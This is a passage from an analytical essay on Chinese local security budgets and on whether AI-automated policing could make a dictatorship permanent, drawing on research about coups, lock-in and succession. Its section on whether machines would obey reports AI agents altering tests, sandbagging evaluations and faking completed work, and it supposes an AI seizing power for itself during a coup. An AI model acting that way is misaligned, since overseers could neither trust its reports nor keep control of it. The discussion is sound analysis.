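Still, local governments had less to spend. Income from land sales fell again in 2025, and the revenue of the local government funds that depend on it dropped by 8.2 per cent. Spending from local general budgets rose by only 0.2 per cent, though from an unusually high level in 2024. MERICS's *China's 2026 budget prioritizes technology, reveals stretched public finances* (2026) calculates that annual interest payments on government debt have risen by more than half since 2019. Payments in January and February 2026 were 22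 per cent higher than a year earlier.

Other kinds of spending have grown faster than security spending. Total general public spending rose by 20 per cent between 2019 and 2025, according to MERICS. Defence spending rose by almost half and social security by 51 per cent. The public security budget planned for 2025 was only about 11 per cent higher than actual spending in 2019. A powerful security lobby would probably have won a larger share, especially under a leader who talks about security as much as Xi does.

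Unpaid bills show the firms' weakness more directly. The central government has been helping local governments clear their debts to companies of all kinds, so camera suppliers are probably not the only ones waiting for payment. Some surveillance contracts build in the risk of not being paid. Shawan's notice listed the project's budget as zero yuan because a public-private partnership was supposed to cover the entire cost. In such an arrangement, a company typically pays for the equipment and the government repays it over several years. If the county runs out of money after the cameras are installed, the company has little hope of winning a lawsuit against the county.

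A supplier in this position can stop providing maintenance, but it would risk losing police work elsewhere. It can also look for other customers, as Hikvision has done. Sales to Chinese public bodies now make up less than a sixth of Hikvision's revenue, so the company depends less on state spending to prevent unrest than it did in 2021.

State ownership makes it harder to say who influences whom. Hikvision's controlling shareholder is China Electronics Technology Group, the state-owned military contractor whose subsidiary supplied the platform in Xinjiang. This connection probably gives Hikvision's managers better access to officials than a private firm would have, but it also means the central leadership can replace the people who run the group. Industry alliances also help to develop technical standards, which a firm can use to favour its own products. This gives the firm influence over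 which cameras the police buy, but does not determine how much they spend.

The police are in a stronger position than their suppliers. Their share of public security spending rose from 50 per cent in 2012 to 57 per cent in 2022, partly because they took over border guards from the People's Armed Police. They advise leaders on how dangerous the country is, and no government can easily stop paying them. If a techno-security complex is driving policy, the police are much more likely than the camera makers to be leading it.

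The firms seem to be mostly suppliers that depend on their customer. They can bribe an official, exaggerate what a product does or sell a bureau data it never asked for, which wastes money. But the big programmes came from Beijing, and sales fell when local governments ran short of money. The pandemic's testing companies were just as vulnerable when the central leadership ended its controls.

Strained budgets may not slow the spread of AI. A county that cannot afford 1,000 new cameras may be able to afford software for its old ones, especially if the software saves the wages of a few contract workers. A shortage of money could therefore push local governments away from visible but wasteful purchases and towards tools that actually replace labour.

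Funding cuts can push the police back towards raising money from fines and seizures. In the spring of 2025 China's top prosecutors launched a campaign against police forces that enforce the law for profit, for example by crossing into other provinces to seize money from businesses. Police bureaus that relied on fines in the 1990s also caused resentment. If software saves a bureau less than it has lost in funding, its officers will still have a reason to make up the difference by taking money from the public.

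## If machines replaced the enforcers: would the regime become permanent?

The firms that sell to Chinese police say their products reduce the number of officers a force needs. China is far from replacing its officers entirely, since the robots its police use today mostly help them see and hear. But several researchers argue that if machines did all the watching, arresting and guarding, and could also put down an uprising, a government would lose an old weakness, its dependence on armed people who may disobey orders. Some argue that it could then stay in power almost indefinitely.

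### Why rulers fear their own enforcers

The people who protect a dictator are often the ones who remove him. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) cite a count of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008. About two-thirds of the changes broke official rules or established conventions, almost half involved the military, and about a third involved open violence.

*Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators* (Svolik 2012) explains why. Police and security agencies handle everyday repression, but they lack the staff, equipment and training to stop tens of thousands of protesters. At that point only the army can save the government, and an army strong enough to do that is also strong enough to take over. Economists call this moral hazard, where an agent acts on someone else's behalf but that person cannot fully control how the agent uses the position. This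 agent problem is most dangerous when the agent is an army that can seize power.

Tunisia's presidents deliberately kept the army weak. They gave it little equipment, barred soldiers from joining even the ruling party, and left repression to the police. When protests overwhelmed the police in the winter of 2010 to 2011, the army's chief of staff defied an order to reinforce them, and President Ben Ali fled the country. Cuba's governments in the 1930s, by contrast, could not keep order without the army, so the army could make demands of them. In 1936 President Miguel Mariano Gómez vetoed a bill that gave soldiers a larger role in rural schools. The army chief, Fulgencio Batista, asked Congress to impeach the president, and Congress obeyed because it expected a coup if it refused.

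Most dictators are somewhere between these extremes and have to bargain. Svolik (2013) argues in *Contracting on Violence* that when only the army can defeat mass opposition, it uses that leverage to demand more from the government. Rulers can also give important posts to people who would lose power with them. In Syria the Assads favoured their own Alawi minority, which gave many officers a reason to fight for the regime after 2011. That worked until late 2024, when much of the army stopped fighting.

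A government can survive a single officer's refusal to obey. In 1989 Xu Qinxian, the commander of China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. Other officers carried out the order, and the party stayed in power.

### What an unreliable enforcer costs

Enforcers can also weaken a ruler by keeping part of the security budget for themselves, even if they never stage a coup. *Strength in Numbers* (Dragu and Gieczewski, 2024) uses a simple model to show how much this matters.

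In the model, a ruler gives a security agency a budget B. The agency spends S of it on security and keeps the rest. The regime's chance of survival is α × S, where α measures the agency's competence. If the regime falls, the agency loses a share γ of what it kept. It does best for itself by choosing

S = B/2 − (1 − γ)/(2αγ)

or zero, if the formula gives a negative number. Even an agency that would lose everything with the regime (γ = 1) spends only half its budget on security, because if it spent the whole budget it would have no gains left to protect. An agency that has moved some of its money abroad spends less than half.

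The ruler wants to survive while keeping as much wealth as possible, and sets the budget knowing how the agency will behave. The table shows the results for a fully competent agency (α = 1), with amounts given as shares of the ruler's wealth. The last row, which is not part of the original model, adds machines that keep nothing for themselves.

| Who provides security | Budget the ruler chooses | Amount spent on security | Chance of survival |
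|---|---|---|---|
| Agency that would lose 80% of its gains | 0.63 | 0.19 | 19% |
| Agency that would lose all its gains | 0.50 | 0.25 | 25% |
| Machines that keep nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |

The survival figures depend on the model's units and don't apply to any real country, but comparing the rows is more useful. The least reliable agency gets the largest budget and provides the least protection. A ruler who replaced it with machines would spend a fifth less and be more than twice as likely to survive.

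This is the strongest theoretical case that AI could end the stability maintenance trap, because it would ease the cost limit and the agent problem at the same time. It is another reason not to treat China's security budget as a measure of control, since some of the budget's growth may be waste.

East Germany's Stasi grew throughout the 1980s. On 8 October 1989 the country's leaders ordered it to begin mass arrests. Local Stasi offices ignored the order, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

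Partial automation might help a ruler too. *Preventive Repression* (Dragu and Przeworski, 2018) distinguishes two ways in which security agents can enrich themselves. They can use political influence to take some of the ruler's gains, or engage in corruption that leaves those gains alone. In the paper's model, the ruler is more likely to survive when agents can use only political influence, because opportunities for corruption distract them from preventing threats. If that is right, software that made bribery harder would strengthen a regime even if its security chiefs kept their jobs and political influence.

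### How machines could end the dependence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) notes that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, which protects the rest of the population in two ways. If a government badly harms the groups its officers come from, those officers may rebel or stand aside while others overthrow it. Individual officers can also refuse particular orders.

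Suppose one of the guards who locked Mrs Lin in the guesthouse had a cousin who had lost a field to the same county. He would probably have locked her in anyway. But if the county had ordered him to beat her, he might have refused, or told a journalist. The county has to consider that risk when it decides what to order, but it would not have to if the guard were a machine.

Kulveit and colleagues think AI could automate much of this work. They add that AI systems do not take bribes, build their own power bases or challenge authority out of conviction "if successfully controlled", and most of the argument depends on that condition.

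The state could also become less dependent on taxpayers. Governments that rely on taxes have a reason to educate people and keep them productive, while those that rely on oil exports need their citizens less. If AI did most of the work in an economy, taxes on its profits could fund the government as oil exports do. This might help Mrs Lin, because a county with another source of income has less reason to sell her field. But if the county took the field anyway, she would have little means of making the county compensate her.

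This could happen without anyone planning it. Each agency might adopt AI because it is cheaper or because a foreign rival has adopted it, and citizens would gradually lose influence. If suppressing disputes took very little money or labour, the grievance loop could continue for decades without pressuring the government to reform. Officials would also have less reason to make the concessions that Chen thought had helped the party survive.

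Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, apply similar reasoning to the seizure of power. A coup needs the cooperation of enough soldiers to hold the capital and enough officials to keep the state running. If AI could do their jobs, a very small group might be able to seize power. The researchers worry about AI systems built to obey one leader, systems with secret loyalties planted by an insider, and a few people having exclusive access to the most capable AI.

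A sitting dictator would like the first of these, but the other two could help someone overthrow him. An engineer who secretly changed the software of an automated police force could do what once took several regiments, so automation might reduce the number of people able to stage a coup while making it easier for those who still could.

### What permanence would require

A government that could stop any protest would still face war, bankruptcy and the death of its leaders. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the most detailed case that AI could deal with these threats too. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any mental work people can do.

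Institutions usually change because the people in them die, change their minds or choose successors who want something different. Digital information can stay the same as long as someone keeps enough copies and corrects errors. A regime could therefore write its aims into AI systems, store copies in many places, and use them to check that later systems shared those aims. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its aims for millions of years.

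This requires both AI that reliably keeps the aims it was given and something close to control of the world. Holden Karnofsky had earlier written in *Weak point in “most important century”* that lock-in was among the weakest parts of his case for the importance of this century. He linked to informal notes by Riedel but had no in-depth technical report to support that part. *AGI and Lock-in* fills much of that gap, but it addresses what might be technically possible, not whether any government could achieve it.

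In a summary of his work for Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan points out that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China let people resume fairly normal lives after Mao died. Caplan concludes that succession is the key to making such a regime last. A regime could protect its future leaders from foreign ideas by isolating them, but it would then fall behind its rivals. He therefore fears technology that solves the succession problem, and any movement towards a world government, which would have no rivals to fall behind.

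80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, reports in *Risks of stable totalitarianism* that Caplan put the risk at 5 per cent over the next thousand years. Its own rough estimate is below 1 per cent. Neither figure rests on much evidence, because no such state has ever existed. Caplan himself was not very alarmed. After reading the whole book on global catastrophes that included his chapter, he wrote on Econlib (2008) that nuclear war was the only threat in it that gave him pause.

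From these accounts one can draw up a list of what a permanent regime would need, every year and without exception:

- No revolt succeeds.
- The people who carry out its orders do not defect.
- It survives the death or removal of each leader.
- It can always pay for its control.
- No foreign power defeats it or cuts off something it cannot do without.
- Its machines stay loyal.

Full automation would help most with the first two conditions. Even there, the technology can also help the regime's opponents, since the phone that police use to find an organiser can help the organiser gather a crowd. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu, 2023) models both effects and concludes that the technology may strengthen authoritarian control on balance. Automation could help with the fourth condition if AI made the economy richer, but it is also the reason the sixth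 condition is on the list.

### How long a small yearly risk lets a regime last

A regime can become much harder to remove without becoming permanent. If it has the same chance r of collapsing each year, its chance of surviving n years is (1 − r)ⁿ. The table gives this chance for three values of r.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Years until the odds of survival are even | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving 1,000 years |
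|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 | 13% | about 1 in 600 million |
| 0.2% | 346 | 82% | 14% |
| 0.02% | 3,465 | 98% | 82% |

Someone who lives for 80 years under the regime in the first row has an 80 per cent chance of seeing it collapse, compared with only 15 per cent under the regime in the second row. The second regime is severely entrenched, though it will probably be gone within a few centuries.

Cutting the regime's annual risk of falling from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent would be difficult, because automation leaves several of the risks in place. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the 2 per cent consists of 0.4 points for revolt, 0.6 for a coup or a refusal to obey, 0.5 for a succession crisis, 0.3 for running out of money and 0.2 for defeat from outside. Perfect machines would remove the first two risks and leave 1 per cent. The time until the regime is as likely as not to have fallen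 would then double from 34 years to 69. If the machines themselves had a 0.3 per cent chance each year of failing or turning on the ruler, that time would drop to 53 years. The regime could reach 0.2 per cent only by also removing most of the risk from succession, finance and war.

Assuming a constant, known risk is a simplification. The risk rises when a leader dies, and nobody knows which row of the table a fully automated regime would belong in. This uncertainty makes very long survival more likely than the average risk would suggest. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that such a regime has a 2 per cent yearly risk of falling, and a 10 per cent chance that its yearly risk is only 0.002 per cent. The average is 1.8 per cent, and a regime with a steady risk of 1.8 per cent would almost certainly fall within a thousand years. But the actual chance of surviving that long would be almost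 10 per cent, because a regime with the lower risk would nearly always survive. It is therefore reasonable to think permanence unlikely and still worry about it.

The People's Republic of China has lasted 77 years, but this is only weak evidence that its yearly risk of collapse is low. A state with a 2 per cent yearly risk would last that long about one time in five, and a state with a 0.2 per cent risk about six times in seven.

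### The engineers, operators and suppliers

Machines need people to repair, update and direct them, so a ruler who replaces soldiers with machines comes to depend on engineers. If 20,000 engineers and operators ran the machines that had replaced China's two million police, one engineer walking out would matter as much as a hundred officers doing so, and 20,000 people can agree on a plan more easily than two million. But the government could pay each of them ten times a police officer's wage and still spend only a tenth of the old wage bill. It could also watch them much more closely than it watched the police.

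Engineers and operators have so far done little to restrain authoritarian uses of AI. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six AI systems in different countries, including the platform that flagged people in Xinjiang. It found that authoritarian uses resulted from choices by developers, administrators and users alike, so many people were in a position to act differently. But the study also found that users complied so poorly with human oversight procedures that the procedures had no effect. A ruler may have good reason to worry about disloyal engineers, but citizens would be unwise to count on engineers to resist.

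Suppliers are another weak point. An automated police force needs chips, batteries, spare parts and a lot of electricity, and a country that imports any of these can lose its supply. A cutoff would take time to have an effect, because machines already in service would keep running and a government that feared a cutoff would have built up stocks. Eventually it could make the parts itself, at a higher price.

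The ruler may be in the most danger while machines are replacing the enforcers. Svolik observes that soldiers who have gained a privileged position try to keep it. An army that learned it would be redundant in five years would have a strong reason to act while it still could. A careful ruler would therefore first automate dull jobs that nobody minds losing, such as watching video, and leave the armed units until last. The technology is arriving in the same order, though for technical reasons.

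AI systems might eventually do the engineering too. Even fewer people could then sabotage the force, and the ruler would depend more on machines that nobody else could check.

### Who inherits the machines

Suppose the machines obey whoever holds a master key. An aging leader who gives a copy to his heir makes it possible for the heir to remove him immediately. But if he shares it with no one, nobody will control the most powerful force in the country when he dies.

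He could divide the key among a committee of seven and require any four to agree. But any four could then depose him while he was still alive, so he has good reason to put this off. After his death, the first member to win over three colleagues would command everything. The losing side would have no friendly general to take refuge with, as it might have had in an older kind of dictatorship. A long civil war therefore seems less likely, but the members would have more to fear from one another and more reason to strike first.

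Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that a regime could get around this by writing its aims into the machines. The machines could then refuse to obey any leader who tried to change those aims, so it would matter less who held office. It is hard to see why a dictator would agree to be bound in this way, though a founder who cared more about a doctrine than about personal power might, as might an elderly leader who distrusted every possible heir. But the aims would need interpreting as the world changed, and whoever interpreted them would have much of the power.

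Extending leaders' lives, which 80,000 Hours lists among the developments Caplan feared, would only delay the problem. A leader able to live to 150 could still die in an accident, or lose his judgement when nobody could remove him.

In a forum debate, *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?*, one participant compares a regime's control of its people to an animal's control of its cells. Animals have kept their cells under control for hundreds of millions of years, although any cell might "rebel". Every animal still dies, many from cancer, which is a rebellion of this kind, but the type of organism has lasted. By the same reasoning, AI could make dictatorship a more durable form of government even if each dictatorship still ended.

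### Whether the machines would obey

Nobody has built an automated police force, so there is no direct evidence of how obedient one would be. But the evidence on current AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, should worry a dictator who plans to rely on them.

Developers have repeatedly caught AI models exploiting loopholes in how their work is scored. For example, a coding agent told to make a program pass its tests may alter the tests instead of fixing the program. Researchers have also found models that deliberately underperformed on evaluations, which is known as sandbagging.

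In a police system, an AI agent might cheat by closing an alert without checking it or recording a home visit that never happened. Human grid workers already invent incidents to meet their targets. This is shirking rather than mutiny, and governments can survive a lot of it, but it would still be a serious problem for a regime whose case for automation rested on machines not shirking. A police ministry might train its AI agents more strictly than AI companies do now, but agents that cheat in tests would make it hard to tell whether the training had worked.

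Unlike people, machines also tend to fail together. If a thousand police units each had a 1 per cent chance of refusing an order, independently of the others, about ten would refuse and the rest would obey. That is roughly what happened when Xu refused in 1989. If all thousand units ran the same model, with the same chance of refusing, they would usually all obey, but one time in a hundred the entire force would refuse. A regime with a 1 per cent chance of such a failure each year would have an even chance of surviving 69 years, even if it had no other problems.

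The ruler could have several different models monitor one another. This would make a simultaneous failure less likely, but bad behaviour might spread between agents that observe one another. He could also give human officers a switch that turned the machines off. Whoever controlled the switch could disarm the state, so they would have the same bargaining power as the soldiers the machines replaced.

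A participant in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it, and cannot easily use people to keep it under control. If the AI has aims of its own, the coup may give it an opportunity to take power for itself. The same is true for a ruler who already holds power and dismisses his human forces. Those forces might have disobeyed him, but they were also the only people who could have protected him if the machines did.

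Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that authoritarian states are just as vulnerable as democracies to losing control of autonomous AI. Veitch is a legal scholar writing about the limits of law more than the technical behaviour of AI systems, so the argument does not establish how likely such a loss is. But it corrects an unexamined assumption in many accounts of AI and dictatorship, that a state strict enough to control its people can also control its software.

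Kulveit and colleagues raise the possibility that leaders might come to rely on AI for advice and for drafting and carrying out laws, until they no longer understood what the state was doing. Even if every system followed its instructions, the state as a whole could begin to put its own survival above anything its leaders wanted. The repression would then continue, but the party that set it up would have lost control of it.

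Better methods for training and checking AI could remove many of these doubts. Researchers have strong reasons to develop them, because ordinary users also want AI that does what it is told. But reliably obedient AI would make a lasting dictatorship much more plausible, because methods that make AI loyal to its owner work for any owner, including the regime.

### Where China stands

China meets two of the six conditions fairly well. No revolt has come close to succeeding since 1989, and the protests researchers still record are mostly local and about money or property. Defeat in war seems unlikely to end the regime, since few governments would invade a nuclear-armed country of 1.4 billion people. But China still competes with richer and freer countries, and its citizens can compare it with them. Caplan's dilemma therefore applies to China in a way it would not to a world government.

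The condition about money is less secure. Beijing can pay for its own forces, but a long slump would further strain the local governments that do most of the spending.

China does not meet the condition about defection, at least not through AI, because people still carry out almost all arrests, escort petitioners home and hold the weapons. They have stayed loyal since 1989 for reasons that predate AI, including the party's control of appointments and the division of surveillance among many agencies. These methods have worked well, but they manage the regime's dependence on enforcers without removing it. China also has not tested whether machines would keep following orders, because it has so far given them few orders that they could refuse.

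The regime is furthest from meeting the succession condition. Xi Jinping, who turned 73 in 2026, had the two-term limit on the presidency abolished in 2018 and has not publicly named a successor. Better surveillance may help him detect rivals while he is in charge. After he leaves power, it will help whichever faction gets control of the police platforms first.
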